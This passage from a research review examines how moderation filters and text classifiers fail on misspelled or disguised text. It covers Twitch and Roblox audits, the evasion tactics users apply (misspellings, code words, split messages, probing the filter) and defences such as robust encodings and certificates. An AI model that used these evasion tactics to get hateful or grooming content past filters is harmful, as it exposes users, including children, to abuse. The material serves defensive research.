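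The match between people and the model's internal values is limited evidence, because Aggarwal and Zesch took those values from one neural network and used the resulting list against all 12 classifiers rather than tailoring the attack to each one. They also tested the participants' list only on the dataset it came from. On another dataset with fewer swear words, altering one word from the published lists lowered F1 by 1%, while altering every word lowered it by 35%. Where hatred doesn't depend on particular words, an evader who wants to stay readable may gain little from misspelling.

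### A closed test of Twitch's filter

A working filter can differ from a research model in its training data, its rules and the checks around it, so some studies test working filters directly. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audits AutoMod, a filter that Twitch offers to live streamers. The researchers created streams that only the research team could see. One automated account sent messages, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held back. Most of the messages that neither account recorded contained particular slurs, and the researchers suspect that Twitch removed these messages before AutoMod processed them.

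The misspelling test used 50 offensive words or phrases that AutoMod always blocked when correctly spelled. GPT-4o wrote sentences containing altered versions of them. AutoMod blocked 42% of the sentences with phonetic respellings, 22% with added spaces, 20% with added punctuation, 14% with a combination of methods and 4% with letters hidden behind symbols. It blocked none with the letters in reverse order, but people may not be able to read those either.

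With only 50 sentences for each type, the 42% could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 56%, and the 4% anywhere from 1% to 14%. GPT-4o also wrote a different sentence for each version, so more than the spelling changed. Still, the drop from 100% is too large for either problem to explain. For some very common slurs, AutoMod caught every alteration except reversal. Shukla and colleagues did not ask readers whether they could understand the altered words, and GPT-4o may not disguise words as users do.

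AutoMod also failed without any misspellings because it missed context. At its strictest setting, it blocked 22% of hateful messages from four existing datasets. On the two datasets of implicit hate, which use stereotypes and insinuation more than slurs, it blocked 6% and 7%. When the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 offensive, slur-free posts that AutoMod had missed, it blocked all of them. It also blocked 98.5% of test sentences that used sensitive words in a supportive or educational way, which Twitch's guidelines allow when the intent is clear.

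These tests suggest that AutoMod depends heavily on recognising particular words. Misspelling such a word hides it from the filter, but a writer can get the same result by leaving the word out. Even if AutoMod recognised every misspelled word, it would still miss most of the implicit hate in these datasets, and it might block even more harmless messages that mention a sensitive word.

Shukla and colleagues did not test messages split over several lines, nor did they test code words separately, although implicit hate can include them. They did send 100 hateful messages, first alone and then mixed with 100 harmless ones. AutoMod blocked the same 35 hateful messages both times, so it seems to judge each message by itself. It would probably miss an insult split into parts that each look harmless.

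Hartmann and colleagues audited commercial moderation services in 2025, including one from OpenAI. According to the summary by Shukla and colleagues, most of the services missed too much implicit hate and blocked too much educational content, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use positively). The services also often relied on words that name a group, such as "black". These failures to understand context suggest that AutoMod's dependence on particular words is common, but they don't show how well the services handle misspelling.

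### Users who try again on Roblox

Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, observed what people do when a filter blocks them, which the Twitch audit could not show because its researchers controlled every message. Roblox is a gaming platform popular with children. The researchers recorded the chat window on public servers of four games and used character recognition software to extract 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox replaces blocked text with hash marks, which appeared in 88,273 of the messages, or 4.3%.

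To study evasion, Kaushik and colleagues examined 12,612 messages from 94 users whom the filter had blocked before. They selected users with at least seven masked messages, covering different games and different shares of masked messages, and stopped when additional users no longer revealed new techniques. They found several:

- Misspelling: users respelled blocked words by sound, added or removed letters, changed the spacing, or replaced letters with digits and symbols.
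- Code words: users replaced a blocked word with an abbreviation or another expression that the rest of the conversation made clear.
- Splitting: users spread a word or sentence over several messages, so that no single message contained all of it.
- Rewording: users changed the order of a sentence or wrote numbers out as words.
- Probing: users tried several versions to find out what the filter would allow.

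Splitting was the most frequent technique in the reviewed sample, but Kaushik and colleagues do not give counts for each technique, so their results do not show what share of evasion involves misspelling. Their categories also overlap. Kaushik and colleagues use one exchange as an example of both splitting and code words, and they count as code words some shortened swear words that another researcher might call misspellings. A user probing a filter may also misspell a word on one attempt and split it on the next.

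Unlike these techniques, missing context can cause the filter to fail even when no one is trying to evade it. The filter often masked isolated explicit words but missed harm that developed over several messages, including bullying and the sexual grooming of children. Each message might look ordinary on its own. A spelling corrector would not help with such conversations, or with code words and many split messages.

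In some of the misspelling cases, Roblox masked a word in a user's message, and the user then sent what seemed to be the same word in an altered form that stayed visible. This sequence is better evidence of intent than a misspelling alone, because many Roblox users are children who make ordinary spelling mistakes. It is still not conclusive, since the hash marks hide the original word and the researchers had to infer it from context. The character recognition software also often read hash marks as "H" or "4", and a similar mistake inside a word could look like a deliberate substitution.

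### Why a recording does not give an evasion rate

It might seem possible to count the disguised messages in the Roblox recording and calculate how often users get past the filter. If $E$ is the number of disguised messages that get through and $B$ is the number that the filter blocks, the rate is

$$\frac{E}{E+B}.$$

The recording includes some of the messages in $E$, but $B$ can't be determined from it, because nobody outside Roblox can tell whether a masked word was disguised or correctly spelled. The same visible messages are therefore consistent with very different evasion rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 disguised messages got through. If 1% of the 88,273 messages with masked text contained a blocked disguise, there were about 883 failures and the evasion rate was 53%. If 20% did, there were about 17,655 failures and the rate was 5%.

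Researchers can also miss part of $E$. A disguise that only members of a group understand may look like noise to an outsider. Users who always got past the filter on their first attempt, who could include the most skilled evaders, would have had no masked messages, so they could not be among the 94.

The transcription process may also have removed some retries. The researchers deleted messages that were more than 85% similar to another to avoid counting a message twice when it stayed on the screen. A 20-letter message resent with one letter replaced is 95% similar to the original by the measure they used to check their transcripts. If they also used that measure to find duplicates, they could have deleted retries with small spelling changes.

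Even with complete counts, the evasion rate would depend on whether it is measured per attempt or per person. Someone who fails four times and succeeds on the fifth attempt has an evasion rate of 20% per message, but still gets the word past the filter. The rate per message is more useful for estimating how much harmful text appears in a chat, while the share of people who eventually succeed is better for judging whether the filter can stop a persistent user.

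The Twitch audit has the opposite gap, because Shukla and colleagues chose the alterations themselves. They knew how many altered messages they sent and how many AutoMod blocked, but to predict how much disguised text gets through in real chats, they would also need to know how often users choose each type of disguise. A platform could measure both how often users choose each type and how often its filter blocks it, if it kept messages as users typed them. Its staff could take a random sample, judge which messages contain disguised words, and follow what the senders wrote next. The sample would need to include both blocked messages and those that got through without any warning from the filter, or staff would again miss the disguises that work best.

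### How evaders differ from search programs

A Roblox user sees only what the filter masks, not the probabilities that guide most search programs. But when Roblox masks part of a message, the user learns which words triggered the filter, which a greedy search has to work out. The participants in Aggarwal and Zesch's study chose sensibly even without this information. People may therefore need fewer attempts than a search program to find the right word.

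They also make fewer attempts, since few people would type hundreds of spellings by hand. Platforms can slow search programs by limiting how fast an account can post and by banning suspicious ones. Shukla and colleagues stayed within Twitch's limits, but repeated bans still forced them to create 30 accounts. They sent about 300,000 messages in total, an average of 10,000 per account, so a patient attacker could still have run a long search.

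Search programs alter spellings to change a classifier's decision, so they can produce forms that no person would choose. People who misspell words deliberately still want others to understand the message, and shared spellings make that easier. Most of ANTHRO's forms of the five offensive words had at least 50 users on Reddit. A classifier can learn shared spellings, as it can learn the habitual abbreviations of call-centre agents, so spellings that have already spread are probably easier to catch than the number of possible alterations would suggest.

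The advantage for developers may be temporary. Most search programs start over with each text, while people remember which spellings worked and can copy them from others. Kaushik and colleagues predict that users will invent new tactics whenever moderation improves. Their recordings show individuals adjusting after a block, but the prediction is untested because the researchers did not compare behaviour before and after a change to the filter. A fixed collection of disguised spellings is likely to become less useful as a test, because developers can train classifiers on it while users move on to other spellings.

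## Experiments with remedies and proofs of robustness

Developers can protect a classifier by correcting spelling before it reads the text, by training it on text with errors, or by changing how it represents words. They can also build a classifier for which they can prove that certain errors never change the decision. Any of these remedies may lower accuracy on messages without errors. If a remedy raises accuracy on altered messages by $g$ percentage points and lowers it on clean ones by $c$, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of altered messages exceeds

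$$\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

If all mistakes are equally serious, a remedy that raises accuracy by 18 points on disguised messages and lowers it by 2 on ordinary ones breaks even when 10% of messages are disguised. A spam filter could easily receive that many. A service that sorts customers' requests rarely faces errors chosen to mislead it, so its operators should judge a remedy by the gain on ordinary typos, which is usually much smaller.

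### Correcting the spelling first

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, placed a word recogniser in front of several classifiers. For each word, this small neural network receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, ignoring their order. It uses these and the surrounding words to choose the intended word from a list of 10,000. They trained it to restore film reviews that a program had filled with typos.

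The recogniser needs a fallback for words it can't identify. It can pass the word on unchanged, replace it with the neutral word "a", or use a second recogniser that has a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

To test these versions, the researchers tried every allowed edit in a review until one changed the decision. An edit could drop or add a letter, swap two letters, or replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, but only inside words of at least four letters. Because this search covers every possible single edit, the one-edit result is the exact worst case for this set of errors. For two edits, the researchers used a greedy search, which may miss some failures. The table gives BERT's accuracy on single-sentence film reviews.

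| Remedy | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random edits | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Training on searched edits | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Open-source spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, with second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

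Loss of meaning explains little of the damage. Readers judged that 48 of 50 altered reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

The version that replaces unrecognised words with "a" resisted the attacker's search best, even though it got 10.6% of misspelled words wrong, compared with 6.9% for the version with a second recogniser. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of different outputs an attacker can produce by misspelling a word. If most unrecognisable spellings of "beautiful" become "a", the attacker has few options left to try. Swapping inner letters doesn't change the output at all, because the recogniser ignores their order, and accuracy with this version stayed at 88.3% under such swaps.

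By the formula above, replacing unknown words with "a" is worthwhile on film reviews if more than about 6% of messages contain an edit found by search. On MRPC, which uses pairs of news sentences, the threshold is about 18%. There the recogniser replaced correctly spelled names that it didn't know, and accuracy on clean text fell from 89.0% to 84.0%. Leaving unknown words unchanged did not reduce accuracy on clean text, and it raised accuracy after one edit from 60.0% to 84.5%. The test covered only 200 pairs, but it suggests that the choice of fallback should depend on how much the task relies on names and other rare words.

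A corrector can also turn one valid word into another. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues count 26 dictionary words one letter away from "like", including "Mike" and "Nike". Correction can also remove useful signs of dialect or emphasis. Giving the classifier both the original and the corrected text would preserve these cues, but Pruthi and colleagues did not test this.

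Correction is also weaker against an attacker who can misspell more than one or two words. Jones and colleagues tested a corrector of the same kind against an attacker allowed one edit in every word. BERT's accuracy fell to 53.2% on film reviews and to an average of 35.3% over six tasks. Even a perfect spelling corrector would miss most grammatical errors, code words and split messages.

### Training on text with errors

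Brom retrained the Laya classifier after adding typos and similar noise to half of its training requests. Compared with the same training on clean text, this raised accuracy on requests with mixed noise by 1.6 points in Portuguese (95% interval 0.7 to 2.4) and 0.8 points in English (0.1 to 1.5). Accuracy on clean requests was 0.3 points higher in both languages, a difference that could be due to chance.

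In Portuguese, training with noise reduced the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 noisy requests from 70 to 54, compared with 36 on clean text. This removed about half of the extra errors and required no new labels. Accuracy on noisy requests was 94.6%, just short of the 95% target that Brom had set for decisions without human review, so the software would still have to pass some of them to a person. The result is exploratory, and the test used the same kinds of noise as the training.

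Yin and colleagues trained BERT on the grammatical errors that a greedy search had found most damaging. Adding a small number of these examples raised accuracy on corrupted sentence pairs from MRPC from 46% to 82% and barely changed accuracy on clean text. In the main experiment, the same search changed 31.3% of BERT's correct decisions on this task, which would have left accuracy at about 59% rather than 46%, so this test may have used different settings.

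This gain of 36 points looks far better than the 1.2 points that Pruthi and colleagues got from training on typos found by search. However, the corrupted pairs seem to have stayed the same throughout, so their errors were chosen to fool the original BERT. A new search against the retrained model would probably have found other errors that fooled it. Pruthi and colleagues did run a new search, and their retrained models failed on misspellings of words that had not been altered in training. The number of possible errors may also matter, since a preposition has 29 possible replacements in the grammatical test, whereas a long word has hundreds of possible misspellings.

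*How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (Heigold et al., 2017) tested whether training on one kind of error also helps models handle other kinds. According to Sperduti and Moreo, Heigold and colleagues made four versions of the training text: one clean, one with the inner letters of each word scrambled, one with 10% of neighbouring letters swapped, and one with 10% of letters replaced. They trained separate models on each version and tested every model on every kind of error. All the models did noticeably worse on kinds of error they had not trained on.

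The tasks in that study, translation and labelling words with grammatical features, depend on small details of spelling. Classifying a whole message depends less on such details, so misspellings might harm a classifier less. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), whose work Sperduti and Moreo also describe, tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. These models still struggled with misspellings after further training on misspelled examples. Developers can test their own classifier on a kind of error that they left out of the training text.

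Errors in the training text also become outdated as people adopt new spellings. Sperduti and Moreo add that such text usually overrepresents some kinds of misspelling and can't cover every combination of letters. This matters little for ordinary typos, because people keep making similar ones, but more for a filter whose users change their spellings each time it blocks them.

### Reading letters instead of word pieces

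In the tokenizer comparison, ByT5, which reads English letter by letter, lost the least accuracy from spelling and grammar errors. But Pruthi and colleagues found that reading letters made a classifier more vulnerable to an attacker who searches for damaging edits. One such edit lowered the accuracy of a model that read whole words from 79.2% to 58.6%, and that of a similar model that read only letters from 70.3% to 32.6%.

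They attribute this to the number of different inputs a search can try. A model with a fixed list of words treats almost every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, while a model that reads letters receives each one as a different input, and one of them may push the decision the wrong way. A design that copes well with a typical typo can therefore do badly against the worst one, so average-case and worst-case tests may rank the same designs differently.

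*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google system that reads individual characters but is designed to give all misspellings of a word similar vectors. It encodes up to 16 characters of each word as 24 binary digits each, and a small network reduces the resulting 384 numbers to 256. The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages to place altered versions of the same word close together and different words far apart.

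They then trained a small version of BERT on AG News, short news items in four categories, with different word representations. SentencePiece and byte-pair encoding use subword tokens, and fastText averages the vectors of short letter sequences. The table shows averages over three programs that search for harmful typos, including TextBugger and DeepWordBug.

| Word representation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after search | Attack success rate |
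|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece | 89.8% | 25.8% | 71.3% |
| Byte-pair encoding | 90.8% | 29.2% | 67.8% |
| fastText | 92.6% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
| RETVec without its trained network | 93.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% |
| RETVec | 93.7% | 51.7% | 44.8% |

RETVec did best, but the search still succeeded on nearly half of the texts. The trained network added little protection against the search, although it helped considerably when random typos were frequent. Most of the gain in the table therefore came from the way RETVec encodes letters, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that reading letters makes a model more vulnerable. The two studies differed in design and in their texts (one used news items of about 45 words, the other single sentences), and neither shows which difference matters.

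On common human misspellings, RETVec was clearly better than the alternatives only when more than 30% of the words contained an error, a rate few writers reach. On clean text, RETVec had the highest average accuracy over four datasets with small models trained from scratch, but a full-size BERT pretrained with it scored slightly lower than one with SentencePiece on a set of eight language tasks (79.1 against 79.6).

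Google also tried RETVec on a model from its email spam filter, presumably Gmail's. Replacing SentencePiece with RETVec let the model catch 38% of the spam it would otherwise have missed. Recall, the share of spam the model catches, rose by about 0.51 points. These two figures imply that the old version missed about 134 in every 10,000 spam emails and the new one about 83. The share of genuine emails wrongly marked as spam stayed at 0.80%.

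These are the company's own figures, from an internal test set that outsiders can't examine. Bursztein and colleagues do not say how many of the additional catches contained misspellings, so RETVec may have helped for other reasons, such as better handling of some languages. A test on stored emails also can't show how spammers would respond to the new filter.

### Facebook's pipeline for engagement bait

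Engagement bait is a post that urges people to like, share or comment so that it spreads further. Bhalerao and colleagues at Facebook and New York University built a pipeline to detect such posts even when the wording is disguised. One cleaning rule joins letters separated by the same character, turning "l.i.k.e" into "like", and another replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters. The pipeline then gives each word a vector based on how closely its spelling resembles that of several hundred reference words, so a small change in spelling should change the vector only slightly.

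The study measures performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen engagement-bait post higher than a randomly chosen other post. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC figures also come from the company itself.

| System | Original posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's pipeline | 0.704 | 0.673 |
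| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT with the cleaning rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| FastText | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| FastText with the cleaning rules | 0.763 | 0.723 |
| FastText, trained partly on altered posts | 0.786 | 0.649 |

On altered posts, the pipeline's AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.67, while that of a rival based on FastText fell from 0.76 to 0.64 according to the paper's abstract (0.63 in the table of results). The abstract presents this as a success for the pipeline, but the rival's lead on original posts was larger than the pipeline's lead on altered ones. When the researchers gave FastText the same two cleaning rules, it beat the pipeline on both original and altered posts. The rules account for most of the protection, and the new word vectors may not be worth using.

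The altered posts were also unlike real ones, because a program disguised every word of more than two letters, choosing at random from ten kinds of alteration. The cleaning rules target five of those ten, so their benefit depends on how often people use those five.

### Robust encodings

Failing to find typos that cause errors doesn't prove that a classifier is safe, so Jones and colleagues reduce the number of different inputs that typos can produce until a program can check them all. They group words that typos could confuse and replace each word in a message with its group's code, so that the classifier receives only the codes.

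Suppose a language had only the words "at", "aunt" and "abet". "Aut" could be a typo of "at" or "aunt", and "aet" a typo of "at" or "abet". A developer could put "at" and "aunt" in one group and leave "abet" in a group of its own. Each group's code is its most common word, and a typo that several words share gets the code of the most common of those words.

| The writer means | The writer types | The classifier receives |
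|---|---|---|
| at | "at" or any allowed typo | at |
| aunt | "aunt" or any allowed typo, such as "aut" | at |
| abet | "abet" or a typo that only this word has, such as "abeet" | abet |
| abet | a typo that a more common word shares, such as "aet" | at |

A message that contains each of these words once can be misspelled in thousands of ways, but it has only $1\times1\times2=2$ possible encodings. The developer runs the classifier on both. If it classifies both correctly, no allowed combination of typos can make it fail on this message.

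The example also shows the cost, since the classifier can no longer distinguish "aunt" from "at". Putting all three words in one group would leave a single encoding to check but erase another distinction. To balance these aims, Jones and colleagues look for a grouping $C$ with a high value of

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C).$$

Stability, $\mathrm{Stab}$, is higher when the typos of common words lead to fewer different codes. Fidelity, $\mathrm{Fid}$, is lower when common words share a code. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how much fidelity counts in the total and is set to 0.3. The program starts with each of 100,000 common words in its own group and keeps merging groups as long as this raises the total. A string that is neither one of these words nor a typo of one becomes a marker for an unknown word, so rare names disappear.

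The method allows one edit in every word, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. A single-sentence film review has about $10^{97}$ such versions on average, but for 66% of the reviews, all versions share one encoding. The next table gives average accuracy over six tasks. A worst-case figure is available only for the encodings, because nobody could check every version for the other systems.

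| System | Clean text | After a beam search | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | – |
| BERT with a spelling corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

With the encodings, the beam search overestimated worst-case accuracy by 2.1 points. The overestimate may well have been larger for the other systems, whose inputs vary far more.

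Robust encodings lower accuracy on clean text by 10.1 points. By the formula at the start, they are worth using if more than about 13% of messages come from attackers who can search this thoroughly. For ordinary typos they are a poor choice. In the tests for *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, BERT was still 84.2% accurate on film reviews with typos in 20% of the words, while BERT with robust encodings reaches only 83.1% on clean ones. The average also includes RTE, a small test set with two possible answers, where the proven accuracy is 49.8%, no better than guessing.

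The loss of accuracy depends on which errors the proof has to cover. When Jones and colleagues allowed any reordering of a word's inner letters but no other change, worst-case accuracy averaged 81.4%. Few words have the same inner letters in a different order, so the encodings can protect against scrambling while merging far fewer words.

### Certificates for a limited number of edits

Other methods calculate, for each text, how many edits are guaranteed not to change the classifier's decision. They usually count edits by Levenshtein distance, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines as the number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Swapping two neighbouring letters therefore counts as two edits.

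Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, limit how much one edit can affect the classifier's scores. Let $m(x)$ be the lead of the winning category over the runner-up for text $x$, and suppose that one edit can reduce this lead by at most $K$. After $r$ edits, the lead is at least $m(x)-Kr$, so the decision can't change as long as

$$r<\frac{m(x)}{K}.$$

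If $K$ is 1 and the lead is 2.5, the decision stays the same after any two edits. The researchers keep $K$ at or below 1 by dividing each layer's output by the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a difference. One run of the classifier then gives both the decision and the certificate, about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods.

The method proved that 38.80% of AG News texts are classified correctly after any single edit, and 13.93% after any two. These are lower limits, since a text without such a proof may still be safe. But the proofs cover only one or two edits, which is very little damage. A 45-word news item has roughly 240 characters, and the volunteers in the keystroke study left 1.17% of characters wrong even after correcting their typing, which would mean almost three errors in an item of this length.

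The method also works only for convolutional networks, a simpler design than BERT's. Jones and colleagues explain that earlier methods of this kind lose precision as networks get deeper, because the possible effect of an error grows at every layer. These methods therefore give no useful guarantees for a model as large as BERT. Robust encodings avoid this problem because they require only running the model on each possible input.

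*CERT-ED* (2024) certifies edits to whole words, which an attacker may add, delete or replace. It uses randomised deletion, in which a program deletes words at random many times and the classifier votes on what remains. A simple bound shows why this leads to a proof. Let $d$ be the probability of deleting each word, and $v$ the share of votes for the winning category. If an attacker changes $r$ words, all of them disappear with probability $d^r$. In those cases the original and the altered text leave the same words behind, so the votes are the same. Even if every other vote changed, the category would keep its majority as long as

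$$v-(1-d^{\,r})>\tfrac12.$$

With $d=0.9$, the certificate covers one changed word if the winning category has more than 60% of the votes, and five if it has more than 91%. It cannot cover seven, even if the vote is unanimous. Deleting 90% of the words leaves four or five from an average AG News item but only one from a ten-word request, so the approach suits long texts better. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong because the program estimates the vote share from a sample.

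On four of five datasets, *CERT-ED* was more accurate than an earlier method that covers only replaced words, and its certificates covered more altered versions of each text.

A company can calculate either kind of certificate for the message it receives, without knowing what the writer meant to type. If the certificate covers two edits and the writer made at most two, the intended message would have received the same category. That category may still be wrong, because the certificate only shows that the errors didn't affect it.

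### What the proofs leave out

Each proof holds only for the errors its designers allowed.

| Method | Errors that the proof covers | Examples outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust encodings | One letter edit in every word, with the first and last letters fixed | "th" for "the", a missing word |
| Levenshtein certificate | Any one or two character edits in the whole text, in the published results | Three separate typos, "are" for "is" |
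| *CERT-ED* | A limited number of added, deleted or replaced words | Typos in more words than the limit |

None of the proofs accounts for meaning. A customer who writes "Where is my last payment?" may want a date, while one who writes "Where is my lost payment?" is reporting a problem. The messages differ by one letter, so a letter-based proof for the first holds only if the classifier puts both in the same category. If they belong in different categories, the proof guarantees that at least one is misclassified. Certificates for word edits have the same weakness, because deleting "not" counts as one edit, just like deleting "the".

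Most grammatical errors fall outside the sets of character edits that robustness proofs cover. Replacing "is" with "are" takes three character edits, and omitting an article removes a whole word. A certificate for word edits covers both errors, but it also has to cover every other change to a word, including changes that reverse the meaning. To prove robustness to grammatical errors alone, developers would have to list the changes that leave the correct category the same, and that list depends on the task as well as the language.

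Robust encodings could handle some of these changes. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend easily to synonyms but less easily to rearranged sentences. A program could easily prevent article errors from changing any decision by deleting every "a", "an" and "the" before classification. But the classifier could then no longer distinguish a customer with "few problems" from one with "a few problems".
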